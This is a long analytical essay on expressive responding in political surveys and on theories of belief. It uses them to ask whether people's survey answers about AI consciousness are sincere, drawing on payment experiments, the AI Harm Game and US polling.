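For his reanalysis, Graham collected the raw data from 25 articles and preprints. The data covered 44 American studies and 52 treatments intended to reduce expressive responding, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. He scored every answer on one scale from the most Democratic option to the most Republican, and estimated the effect of each treatment within its own study. He then averaged the estimates with a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.

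Without any treatment, Democrats and Republicans were about 19% of the scale apart on average. The treatments reduced this to about 14%, removing roughly a quarter of the gap. The averages for the main techniques were:

| Technique | Average reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | About 6 points, or a third of the gap |
| Requests or pledges to answer honestly or accurately | About 2 points |
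| Asking the question people would rather answer as well | About 2 points |
| List experiments, which hide individual answers | No detectable reduction |

The crowd photographs and the Florida voting records also provided strong evidence, though from very few studies.

Researchers used the techniques on different topics, in different years and with different samples, so these averages don't prove that money works three times as well as a polite request. Three experiments randomly assigned some people to receive money and others to read a request. The request did as well as the money in two of them and much worse in the third. The result for list experiments is also weaker evidence against misreporting than it looks, because people can still privately enjoy siding with their party when their answers are anonymous. Bullock and Lenz add that list experiments are often too imprecise to detect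 small effects.

Evidence of expressive responding also varied by topic. It was strongest for topics such as the economy, guns, immigration and presidential popularity, and among the weakest for COVID-19. But 29 of the 44 studies covered only one topic, so it is hard to tell whether the topic or the technique caused these differences.

Graham also found that the parties agreed more than the attention to partisan gaps might suggest. Across 242 questions, when the average Democrat's answer was near one end of the scale, the average Republican's was usually near the same end. The correlation between the two averages was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

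The reduction of a quarter could underestimate expressive responding, because some treatments were probably too weak to remove all of it. It could also overestimate deliberate misreporting, because some of the change may have come from better reasoning.

### Where both explanations fail

Graham used the pooled data to test two predictions that follow from both misreporting and congenial inference. One is that people with strong party loyalties should give more expressive answers than people who only lean towards a party. If they are misreporting, they should enjoy cheering for their party more, and if they are making congenial inferences, their loyalty should bias their reasoning more. The treatments narrowed the gap between the parties by about 5 points among strong partisans and about 3 among leaners, but chance could easily explain the difference. Strong partisans also started further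 apart, so the reduction was a smaller share of their starting gap, at 21% compared with 27% among leaners.

The other prediction was that the treatments would reduce the gap more among educated people. A person can cheer for her party, or reason towards an answer that suits it, only if she knows which answer that is, and educated people tend to have a better idea of what each party would like to be true. They may also be better at constructing arguments for conclusions they want to reach. The treatments reduced the gap by 5.8 points among people with no more than a high school education and by 4.4 points among people with graduate degrees. This difference could also be chance, but it is the opposite of what was predicted.

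Some individual studies found the pattern that both explanations predict. Malka and Adelman note that in the experiment with the crowd photographs, the gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 9 points among people without a college education and 25 points among people with one. The pattern disappeared when Graham combined the studies.

This is awkward for both explanations, because each traces expressive answers to party identity, and a stronger identity should then have a larger effect. A defender of misreporting could answer that Graham measured how far people's answers moved, and that the people who most enjoy cheering may be the hardest to move, as the model by Bullock and colleagues implies. But this defence would fit almost any result, so the data don't support it.

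### Experiments that try to separate the two

In *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, Khanna and Sood (2017) tried to stop money from affecting how people read the evidence. They showed respondents a table of invented figures about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25%) and in 21 of the 128 cities without one (16%), so the figures favoured the ban. The other version swapped the column headings, so the same figures counted against the ban. The table is easy to misread because its largest number, 223, suggests the wrong conclusion.

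Respondents had to say which conclusion the figures supported, without being able to look back at them. Some respondents, chosen at random, learned only at that point that a correct answer would earn them 10 cents. The table below gives the share who answered correctly in the first two studies, among people who had done well on a short numeracy test.

| View and payment | Figures suited them | Figures did not suit them | Difference in points |
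|---|---|---|---|
| Against concealed carry, unpaid | 55.5% | 41.0% | 14 |
| Against concealed carry, paid | 53.1% | 57.0% | −4 |
| For concealed carry, unpaid | 54.6% | 42.6% | 12 |
| For concealed carry, paid | 54.0% | 40.1% | 14 |

A ten-cent payment eliminated the bias among opponents of concealed carry but had no effect on the bias among its supporters. Perhaps many opponents had understood the unwelcome figures and preferred not to say so, while supporters had misread them. However, the change among opponents was barely statistically significant. In a third study with a broader sample, payment raised the share of opponents who correctly reported unwelcome figures from 25.6% to 32.5%, and again had no effect on supporters. Khanna and Sood suggest that supporters may feel more strongly about the issue, but they leave the difference between the two groups largely unexplained.

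Announcing the payment late prevents it from making people read the table more carefully, but someone who was unsure what the figures meant could still guess more even-handedly to earn the money. Khanna and Sood acknowledge this and say they did not try to separate the reasons for motivated answers. Graham adds that the surprise works properly only once, because after the first question people may expect a bonus.

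Bias also reappeared when Khanna and Sood asked people to rate the invented study from 0 to 10. Those with a chance to earn 10 cents rated it 0.42 points higher if its result suited them. Without payment, the difference was only 0.08. Khanna and Sood say that bias has a "whack-a-mole nature". A person who reluctantly admits what the figures show can still decide that the study was poor.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, looked for biased reasoning at an earlier stage, when people search for information. They let respondents search before answering each question and paid some of them for correct answers. If money makes people more even-handed, it might lead them to choose less partisan sources. The questions covered contentious matters, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Payment reduced the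 partisan gap in answers by about a third on average, but it had no effect on the partisan divide in which sources people chose.

That result favours misreporting as the explanation for the third of the gap that disappeared. It is not conclusive, because a paid respondent could read her usual source or search her own memory more fairly, and the experiment would not detect either. The other two thirds of the gap remained, and PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* reports the conclusion that survey answers are mostly accurate measures of genuine beliefs, although Peterson allows that the gaps might shrink further if people had more to lose from mistakes.

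Peterson and Iyengar's follow-up study, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, surveyed people in July 2020 about the origins, risks and effects of COVID-19. The partisan gap was as wide as 50 percentage points on some questions, and according to Malka and Adelman, neither 25 cents nor a dollar per correct answer reduced it. On other disputed subjects, where the gap averaged 32 points, 25 cents reduced it by 9 points and a dollar by only 6. If people were weighing the pleasure of cheering for their party against the money, the dollar should have reduced the gap more than 25 cents did.

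### The economy after the 2024 election

In November 2024, Democrats had a much more positive view of the American economy than Republicans did. By April 2025, with Trump back in office, the reverse was true. The switch looks as if people were supporting their party rather than saying what they believed, and Graham tested whether they were. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment, which Graham ran in April and May 2025 with more than 2,800 American adults. Participants predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation before the official figures came out, and a randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

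Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the payment, a moderate difference, and 0.38 more positive with it. The change was not statistically significant. When Graham sorted the predictions only by whether people expected things to improve, stay the same or get worse, payment did not change the gap at all.

Graham also checked whether the money had other effects. Paid respondents spent longer on the questions and looked up information more often, so they were evidently trying harder. He had also asked people to write down their thoughts before they made a prediction, and the thoughts of paid and unpaid respondents hardly differed, so the extra effort had not made their reasoning more balanced. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, though he doesn't rule out a small expressive effect and warns against extending the result to every topic.

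Rholes and Wabitsch used the same survey platform weeks earlier and found that payment removed most of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation forecasts. Their bonus was larger, and they asked people to forecast a single figure. Some people gave enormous numbers. Perhaps payment mainly reduces such extreme answers. If so, it could greatly narrow the measured gap while leaving most Democrats and Republicans nearly as far apart as before.

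### Predicting conduct or measuring belief

Malka and Adelman reviewed 12 articles on expressive responding and found little evidence that large numbers of people are insincere about the facts that divide the parties most. The early payment experiments mostly asked about matters on which the parties differed only mildly, so payment reduced gaps that were already small. Payment often had much less effect when politics was more prominent, as in the questions that named President Bush or dealt with COVID-19. Even in the experiment with the crowd photographs, a large majority of Trump voters gave the right answer.

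They also doubt that removing the influence of partisan loyalty makes answers more useful. Outside surveys, people rarely earn money for being accurate about politics, but their friends often reward them for being loyal. On this view, the term "cheap talk" fits an admission made for two dollars in a private survey better than it fits a loyal answer. Malka and Adelman point out that in the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues, unpaid answers about the facts matched people's voting plans more closely than paid answers did.

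They find further support in an experiment by Robbett and Matthews (2018), who offered everyone money for correct answers. When a respondent's own answer decided whether she got the money, the gap between the parties' answers was about 5 percentage points. When she was one voter in a group that earned the money only if the majority was right, the gap was about 13 points. A single vote rarely decides the result, so a voter loses very little by giving a loyal but wrong answer. The same is true in a real election.

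Malka and Adelman suspect that people often use factual beliefs to justify loyalties they already have, and that a person who has to give up one justification will find another. In a study by Bisgaard (2019), partisans who accepted bad economic news about a government of their own party then held it less responsible for the economy. The respondents who admitted what the handgun figures showed and then criticised the study did something similar. So if a Trump supporter says that the 2020 election was stolen without really believing it, Malka and Adelman would still expect him to act on his loyalty.

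Graham replies that a measure of belief should be judged by how well it measures belief. A man who says the election was stolen but doesn't think so is not a believer, even if he marches with people who are. Loyalty could lead him both to say it and to march, so his answer could predict his behaviour even though belief caused neither.

But Graham doesn't conclude that paid answers are always the better measure. Payment brings people's answers closer to what they believe if it mainly stops them from misreporting. If it mainly makes them reason more carefully than they do in everyday life, their unpaid answers may be closer to the judgements they make outside the survey.

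The usefulness of an expressive answer in a survey about AI consciousness would similarly depend on the survey's purpose. If a respondent writes 0% to side with her friends, her answer may still predict her vote on legal protection for AI systems. But when researchers ask specialists how likely it is that a machine has experiences, they want to learn about the machine, and they learn nothing about it from a specialist's wish to side with her colleagues.

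## When words and actions disagree about what someone believes

Graham, like Malka and Adelman, assumes there is a plain fact about whether someone who says the 2020 election was stolen really believes it. But even when people are trying to be honest, their words, feelings and conduct can conflict.

The encyclopedia entry *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and adds that beliefs are commonly united by their role in producing action. Regarding something as true and acting on it usually go together. For example, a woman who thinks the milk is sour says so and pours it away.

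People's stated beliefs about AI consciousness sometimes don't match their behavior or their private views. For example, a man tells the character in his companion app, "I know you feel this", but a week later answers "no" when a survey asks whether chatbots have feelings. A student says over dinner that AI systems suffer, but keeps using them as before. A survey respondent who privately thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is conscious writes 0%.

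For the purposes of a survey, an answer is sincere if it reports the judgement the respondent reaches when she considers the question. It can be sincere whatever led her to that judgement, and even if she doesn't otherwise act in line with it. Philosophers disagree about how much more than making a judgement it takes to believe something.

### Belief as a pattern of reactions

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her, and a clever comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student. She may know this about herself and be trying to change.

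Whether Juliet believes in equality depends on what belief is. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory, believing something means being inclined to act, think and feel in certain ways. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin says so without hesitation, skates warily, and imagines accidents. Schwitzgebel had stressed earlier, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, that private reactions count as well as visible ones.

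A person can have some of these inclinations and lack others. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. He thinks neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" accurately describes such a person. He compares Juliet to his computer, which is stable unless it has recently printed something. He could call it stable if his son wanted to play games on it, but not if a friend wanted to print a dissertation.

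Other philosophers would say that Juliet has a definite belief. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people believe what they conclude when they weigh the evidence. Gendler uses a separate word, alief, for automatic reactions that conflict with those conclusions. Schwitzgebel objects that automatic reactions respond to evidence too. For example, when he starts parking in a new place, he soon walks the right way without thinking. He also argues that considered judgements don't always respond to evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence against it appeared.

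David Hunter takes nearly the opposite view, that people can believe what their everyday conduct suggests even while they reject it. Schwitzgebel sees some appeal in this, since Juliet's conduct affects her students more directly than her arguments do, but he thinks it leaves out her best assessment of the evidence. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some such cases a person's degree of belief changes with the situation. Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet would then believe while mowing the lawn and thinking about neither students nor equality.

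A single credence, say 0.6 that the races are equal, would describe neither Juliet's certainty when she argues nor her bias when she marks essays. Schwitzgebel gives this kind of variety as one reason why a single number is often inadequate for a degree of belief. A survey that asks for a percentage can accurately record what someone judges when asked and still be a poor guide to how they will treat a chatbot.

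Under this theory, we would need to know more about the student before calling her a hypocrite. Ryle's skater might not warn the others because he would enjoy seeing them fall in, in which case his silence would not be evidence that he thinks the ice is safe. Similarly, the student may assume that her few requests a day make no difference, not know what would help, or not care very much. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola points out that people agree that pigs are conscious but treat them very badly.

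Schwitzgebel insists that such excuses have limits, because with enough of them anyone could count as believing anything. If the student never winces when a flatmate torments a chatbot for fun, and never wonders whether a task might be unpleasant for it, her belief consists of little more than what she says at dinner, though she can still be sincere when she says it.

Moore (2023) argues against this theory in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explaining that it identifies belief with surface patterns, while rival theories identify belief with whatever causes those patterns. On a rival theory, the student might have a definite belief but fail to act on it out of habit or laziness. Under either kind of theory, a survey researcher has to observe more than the student's answer to predict what the student will do.

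### Attitudes kept for certain settings

The student's conviction might also be a different kind of attitude from ordinary belief. Van Leeuwen (2014) argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that people use the word "belief" for at least two attitudes, much as they use "jade" for two minerals. In one of his examples, Jennifer missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 and believes that Thatcher is alive, while Sam, a devout Christian, believes that Jesus Christ is alive.

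Jennifer has what Van Leeuwen calls a factual belief. It guides her choices wherever it is relevant, she draws inferences from it, and she would give it up after reading a single obituary. Sam's attitude is part of his identity, comes with a sense of right and wrong, and depends on special authorities. Van Leeuwen calls it religious credence, but that name could mislead here because the attitude has nothing to do with probabilities, so "identity-bound attitude" is a better description.

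Such attitudes may guide behaviour only in some settings. Van Leeuwen cites research by Astuti and Harris among the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as powerful when building a tomb or explaining an illness, but in other contexts represent death as total annihilation. He also cites Sauvayre's research on people who leave cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt.

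In *Working for Faith*, Van Leeuwen answers the objection that serious Christians live by their faith all week. He agrees that they do and that it is demanding, but he sees the effort as part of what distinguishes faith from ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that the shop closes at six, which people act on without a struggle.

The student fits this description fairly well. She readily makes her claim at a dinner about the future of AI, but doesn't think of it when she has an essay due. If her attitude is identity-bound, a technical paper about language models should change it less than discovering that the people she learned it from had behaved badly. Van Leeuwen was writing about religion, though, and it is an open question whether anyone holds views about AI in this way.

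The distinction is disputed. In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen says his critic Levy argues that factual beliefs come and go too, depending on how intuitive they seem and how fluently people process them. If Levy is right, the student might have an ordinary belief that AIs suffer but lose it in front of a blank text box, where nothing looks like suffering. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, grants that some people plausibly have attitudes like the ones he describes, and compares them to a child who pretends a banana is a telephone while knowing it is a banana. Van Leeuwen also allows for mixed cases.

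If he is even partly right, the student's answer could depend on which setting the survey resembles. A form headed "Your views on the rights of AI" might feel to her like the dinner, while a question about AI placed between questions on broadband speeds might feel like the Tuesday afternoon. She could answer differently in each without misreporting her beliefs.

### How an answer can be sincere and a signal

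A person can tell the truth and please her friends with the same answer. The 10% respondent seems to be choosing between the two, which makes her look like the easiest of the three to call insincere, but she may be doing both.

In *A tribal mind*, Funkhouser (2020) observes that people are biased towards beliefs that their group welcomes. He argues that some of these beliefs, including climate change denial, function as signals for other people to detect and respond to. In a summary of his book *The Signaling Mind*, he calls such states "both genuine beliefs and literal signals" and says that they can be directed at others or at oneself.

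Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale*, a short piece by Funkhouser, gives an example of why the belief has to be genuine. Covid scepticism can win a man approval where most people share it, but it harms him if it leads him to refuse the vaccine. A man who only pretended to be a sceptic could win the same approval and quietly get vaccinated.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan offers a theory of why people might reason their way into such beliefs. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), he points out that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, while the wrong opinion can lose her the trust of people she depends on. She therefore benefits from reasoning towards her group's view even when it is false. Funkhouser adds that the resulting belief serves a function once she holds it, because other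 people notice it.

The same incentives could apply to opinions about AI consciousness. One person's opinion won't change how any company treats its models, but it can immediately draw scorn from the people around them.

Suppose the 10% respondent spends another year among her friends and reasons her way to 0%. When she then writes 0%, she is reporting what she thinks. She is also showing that she is on her friends' side, and her wish to be on it helps explain why she thinks so. If she still thought 10% but wrote 0%, her answer would signal the same loyalty but be insincere. Evidence that an answer signals loyalty therefore doesn't show that the respondent is hiding a different view.

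*Showing our seams*, a reply to Funkhouser, finds his case persuasive but argues that signals also include states that fall short of full belief. One of the respondent's colleagues might say "it's just autocomplete" twice a week without ever asking himself whether a system that predicts text could have experiences. His answer of 0% would then be a habitual phrase put as a number, and calling it his considered view would be almost as odd as calling it a lie.

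Other people may not care whether the belief is sincere or expressive. Westra argues in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that people use two everyday concepts of belief, one for tracking what others take to be true and another for understanding their social identity. When the colleague's friends say that he doesn't believe in conscious AI, they may mostly mean that he is one of them.

It is hard to show that a particular belief signals belonging to a group, because people who adopt their friends' views only as the best evidence they have look much the same from outside. But people who rely on their friends' expertise should change their minds when those friends turn out to be badly informed, while people who mainly want to belong should change theirs when they change friends.

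### The AI Harm Game

Surveys about AI suffering don't measure what people do when sparing an AI means giving something up. Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Caviola designed an experiment, the AI Harm Game, that gives people this choice. *Moral Concern for AI* reports the results for 498 American participants who played it with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

In the PRISM interview, Caviola says that participants first chatted with an AI that the researchers had modified to claim that it was conscious and could suffer. In each of three rounds, participants then chose between two buttons. One harmed the AI and earned them an extra five cents, and the AI described its pain and begged them to stop. The other spared the AI and earned them no bonus, and the AI thanked them. The instructions said that the AI would simulate suffering and that experts could not rule out real suffering. As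 a precaution, the researchers had privately told the model not to experience any true suffering.

Before and after the game, participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to a human's). Most ratings were at or near zero. In an early account of the study, Caviola reports that the mean rose from 9.5 to 15.1 and that participants tended to see the AI's distress as pretence.

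Yet they chose to harm it in only 1.4 of the 3 rounds on average. They gave up about 8 of the 15 cents on offer, and they became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm it, while people who scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy were less reluctant.

The refusals can't all have come from a minority who took the AI's suffering seriously. Because the mean initial rating was 9.5, at most 19% of participants could have given a rating of 50 or more. Even if all of them had refused every time, they would account for only a little over a third of the refusals. The rest must have come from people who initially rated the AI below 50, many of them probably near the bottom of the scale.

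The researchers also ran two variations. In one, they offered more money, and people were more willing to harm the AI. In the other, they told participants that the AI's responses had been written before the study began, so pressing a button only revealed existing text. These participants were, in Caviola's words, "completely willing to harm", and they were much less likely to feel that they had interacted with "someone".

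### What giving up five cents can show

One could argue that these refusals show the ratings were insincere. People take part in such studies for money, and pressing the harm button meant only reading a few disturbing sentences. Someone who gives up money to spare an AI must think it can suffer, so she didn't believe her own answer when she rated its capacity to suffer at zero.

The argument overlooks how little five cents is. Let p be the probability a participant gives to the AI's suffering if she presses the button, v the amount she would pay to avoid causing that suffering if she were certain of it, and b the bonus. If she cares about nothing else, she should refuse when

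p × v > b

If a participant would pay $5 to avoid causing certain pain, she should refuse a five-cent bonus whenever p, her credence that the AI suffers, is above 1%. With a credence of 2%, she can honestly say that she doesn't believe the AI suffers and still spare it, just as someone can avoid a bridge that she thinks is almost certainly safe. She should refuse a 50-cent bonus only if p is above 10%, so we would expect more money to lead to more harm, as it did. The ratings also measure how much participants think the AI can suffer, not how likely they think it is to suffer. A participant who wrote 0 may have been giving her best guess while still having some doubt, which she couldn't express on the scale.

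The refusals would cast doubt on a person's claim to be literally certain, but even someone who made that claim might have had other reasons to spare the AI.

The version with pre-written responses is evidence against the idea that participants hesitated only because the pleas were unpleasant to read, since participants in that version also expected a disturbing text and pressed the button anyway. Caviola concludes that people hesitate when they feel that someone is there, whether or not they think it is conscious. But the result fits a hidden belief in suffering just as well. Pressing the button can't cause new pain if the text already exists, so even a participant who secretly thought that the live AI might suffer would have had no reason to hold back in this version.

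Participants' own explanations point to self-image. They usually said that they didn't think the AI could really suffer but that harming it was still wrong, or that they didn't want to be the type of person who does that. These explanations are also self-reports, and flattering ones, but they show how someone could sincerely write 0 and still refuse. In Funkhouser's terms, the refusal could be a signal to oneself, giving a participant a little evidence that she is kind at a cost of five cents. Actions can be as expressive as survey answers, especially when they cost so little.

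She may also have guessed what the researchers were testing. An AI that begs for mercy next to a button for hurting it looks a lot like a test of kindness, and few people want to seem unkind to an observer, even an anonymous one online. The pre-written version doesn't rule this out, because hardly anyone would think it cruel to continue to the next page of a script.

Calum Chace, who co-hosted the PRISM interview, suggested another possibility, that people changed their minds about the AI when they had to consider doing it real harm. The 5.6-point rise in the ratings is consistent with a small change of this kind. The researchers could have missed a larger but short-lived change, because participants gave their second rating after the game. Someone might think "what if it does?" with her finger on the button and feel silly two minutes later. On Rowbottom's account, her credence really did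 rise and fall, and both ratings were honest.

Comparing individuals would be more informative than the averages. If people who rated the AI at 40 refused far more often than people who rated it at 0, the ratings would seem to reflect something people act on. If both groups refused equally often, the result would be harder to interpret, because either the refusals had little to do with suffering or the ratings didn't reflect what people really thought about it.

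The reverse inference, that participants who harmed the AI didn't believe it could suffer, is no safer. A participant who took the money every time may have thought that the AI could suffer but cared more about the 15 cents. Caviola remarks that people might even start to torture humans for a million.

### Politeness and pretence

People were considerate towards machines long before machines were programmed to plead with them. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had participants work through a tutorial on a computer and then evaluate the computer's performance. Those who gave their evaluation on the same computer were kinder than those who gave it on a different computer or on paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher to her face. Afterwards, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

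Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain such results as habit. People have practised the rules of conversation all their lives, and a few cues, such as language and turn-taking, are enough to make them follow those rules without thinking about what they are talking to. Nass and Moon reject the idea that participants really took the computers for something like people. Inferring hidden belief from behaviour would lead to that conclusion, and would imply that participants in the 1990s secretly worried about a desktop computer's feelings. This is a good reason to distrust the same inference when the machine is a chatbot.

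The habit of treating machines socially may not last. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the early experiments and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer socially. She suggests that the effect may exist only for new technology. If so, people might also grow used to pleading chatbots, and the same game played in ten years could produce far more harm even if nobody's view of AI consciousness had changed.

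Habit doesn't explain the man with the companion app very well, because he deliberately wrote "I know you feel this". Such words are sometimes only a figure of speech, as when someone says that the printer hates her. But he may be engaged in a more sustained pretence, of the kind that Clark and Fischer (2023) describe in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. They propose that people treat a social robot much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. The audience sees a piece of carved wood, takes it as a depiction of a cheeky boy, and joins in the pretence of talking to him. People can laugh at the boy's jokes and take offence at his insults without believing that the dummy is alive.

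If the man treats his app in this way, he is talking to a depicted character, and it may be true within the pretence that the character has feelings. The survey question is about the software. His "no" is then sincere, and it does not contradict his message, which was never a claim about the software.

In one of many replies to Clark and Fischer's article, Kurt Gray and two colleagues argued that people who meet a machine that moves and talks treat it as a real social agent with a mind, not as a representation of one. The pre-written version of the AI Harm Game is also hard to explain with a simple form of the depiction view. A suffering character in a finished script is as much a depiction as one that improvises, yet people hesitated only over the improvising character. A defender could say that improvising with a character involves people more than reading about one. That is plausible,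 but it relies on more than the idea of depiction.

Pretence also requires that the man be able to stop pretending. Some people who use companion apps surely can, and others may no longer notice that they are pretending. His tears wouldn't settle whether he believes, since people also cry at films. It would be stronger evidence of belief if he kept paying for a subscription he no longer wanted, without telling anyone, because he was afraid of what cancelling it would do to her. That would be hard to explain as a game or a show for other people, and a "no" in the survey would then leave out a good part of what he thinks.

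## What the public says, and whether it looks like identity signalling

Published surveys about AI consciousness conflict less than they appear to. Some figures suggest that most Americans think ChatGPT has experiences, others that about one in six thinks any AI does, and others that people rate even an imagined humanlike AI about level with an ant. Differences in wording, scale and sample explain much of the disagreement, and some of these differences could also be mistaken for identity signalling.

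### Why the headlines clash

Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and her colleague Steve Fleming published a survey of 300 Americans in 2024. They found that 67% thought it possible that ChatGPT had conscious experience. When the university publicised the result, it quoted Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

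A later Polish study shows how much that wording depends on the cutoff researchers choose. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 1,736 members of an online panel rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Of these, 74% chose a number above 1, a figure that counts a rating of 3 the same as a rating of 95.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, asks more bluntly in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys whether sentient robots or AIs exist. About a fifth of respondents said yes in earlier waves. In November and December 2024, 17% answered "yes", 45% "no" and 38% "not sure", according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

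The 2026 preprint *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes five experiments with 3,455 participants in total. Participants imagined future AI systems that nobody could tell apart from humans by behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, they thought such a system would be about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

The respondent who privately gives a 10% chance that some current AI is conscious could contribute to all three headlines without changing her mind. On the scale from 1 to 100 she might choose 10, which puts her in the Polish 74%. If an interviewer asks whether sentient AI exists, she says no. And if she has to place an imagined robot on the same scale as a chimpanzee, she may well put it near the bottom. (Her 10 on the first scale is also ambiguous. It could mean a 10% chance of full experience, or certainty that ChatGPT has a faint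 glimmer of it.)

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count people who are unsure. The American figures of 67% and 17% are 50 points apart, but 55% of the AIMS sample didn't say no, which is only 12 points below the 67% who gave ChatGPT some possibility of experience. The comparison is rough because one survey asked about a single chatbot and the other about all existing robots and AIs.

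In the experiments with imagined AI, many participants gave the most advanced systems very low ratings while others gave very high ones, a difference that is also lost in the averages. For example, if 80 people choose 5 and 20 people choose 80, the average is 20, even though nobody chose 20.

People's answers also differ when the question is about the future. In April 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 American adults how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually develop consciousness. No more than 28% chose any one of the six possible answers.

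### Who ends up in the sample

Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to two groups at the same time. Ipsos and other large panels supplied 1,099 people chosen to match the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. Prolific supplied another 1,510 through its "representative sample" option. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
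|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

The Prolific group was more willing to say that sentient AI is possible but less willing to say that it exists. It was also more liberal and more educated. A researcher who saw only the "yes" answers might conclude that secular liberals who know a lot about AI had united behind a sceptical position.

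The analysis by Pauketat and colleagues doesn't support that reading. They estimated how much of each difference between the groups came from age, sex, income, politics and familiarity with AI. Based on these traits, the Prolific group should have scored about 2 points higher than the national group on an index of how much mind people see in AI, but it scored 5 points lower. Something they didn't measure must account for the difference, so adjusting the Prolific answers for demographics wouldn't reproduce the national ones.

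Careless answering is one possible explanation. If a tenth of a sample ticks one of three boxes at random, their answers alone add over 3 percentage points to the share who say sentient AI exists. Large commercial panels may contain more careless respondents than Prolific does, though the AIMS comparison can't confirm this. Random answers are insincere in a sense, but they don't express loyalty to anyone.

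*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found that about as many Americans thought current AIs were sentient in the summer of 2023 as in 2021, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. That is odd if people were judging the AI systems available at the time. Perhaps most people who said yes had a general idea of robots in mind, or had not used the new systems much. The latest AIMS figures date from late 2024, so they too predate the AI that people use now.

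### The argument from political surveys

Paying survey respondents for correct answers narrows the gap between partisans on factual questions about politics, which suggests that some of the unpaid answers are expressive. Answers about AI consciousness may be partly expressive too, because respondents similarly face no consequences for what they say, most know little about the subject, and it provokes both scorn and enthusiasm.

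No published study seems to have tested whether respondents mean what they say about AI consciousness, either by paying for honest answers or by any other method. For now, any inference about their sincerity is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the compared cases are.

Even in politics, paying respondents had little effect on their answers to several questions about COVID-19, so strong feelings about a topic don't necessarily produce insincere answers. The political experiments also began with a measurable gap between groups that everyone could name. A respondent who wanted to help the Republicans knew she was one, and usually knew which answer would help them.

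A person can misreport out of loyalty only if she knows which answer suits her side and privately believes something else. Congenial inference doesn't require a hidden view, but she still needs some idea of which conclusion her side would welcome.

### Which answer is the loyal one?

The model of cheering by Bullock and colleagues assumes that a respondent knows which answer favours her party. It can be extended to a respondent who isn't sure. Let q be the probability she assigns to an answer being the one her side favours. As before, p is the probability that this answer is true, I is the payment for a correct answer, and c is her taste for cheering. The answer now offers an expected c·q of cheering, while the opposite answer offers c·(1 − q). She chooses the answer she thinks is loyal when

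c(2q − 1) ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

The Democrat in the earlier example thought there was a 30% chance that unemployment rose under Reagan, and her taste for cheering was 0.5. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4. If she is certain that "rose" is the Democratic answer, the left-hand side is 0.5, so she cheers. If she is only 80% sure, the left-hand side is 0.3, so she answers honestly. She has to be at least 90% sure to cheer. If she is only 50% sure (q = 0.5), the left-hand side is zero however strong her taste for cheering.

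Probably few Americans are 90% sure what a Democrat or a Republican ought to say about machine consciousness. A Republican might deny it because they believe only God gives souls, or welcome it as an achievement of American industry. A Democrat might want to extend moral concern to a new kind of being, or see the idea as advertising for billionaires.

The parties have also mostly agreed on the dangers of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans considered it very or extremely beneficial. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and found that two-thirds thought the government had done too little to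 rein in AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports almost no difference between the parties on this question, compared with gaps of 65 to 76 percentage points on other issues.

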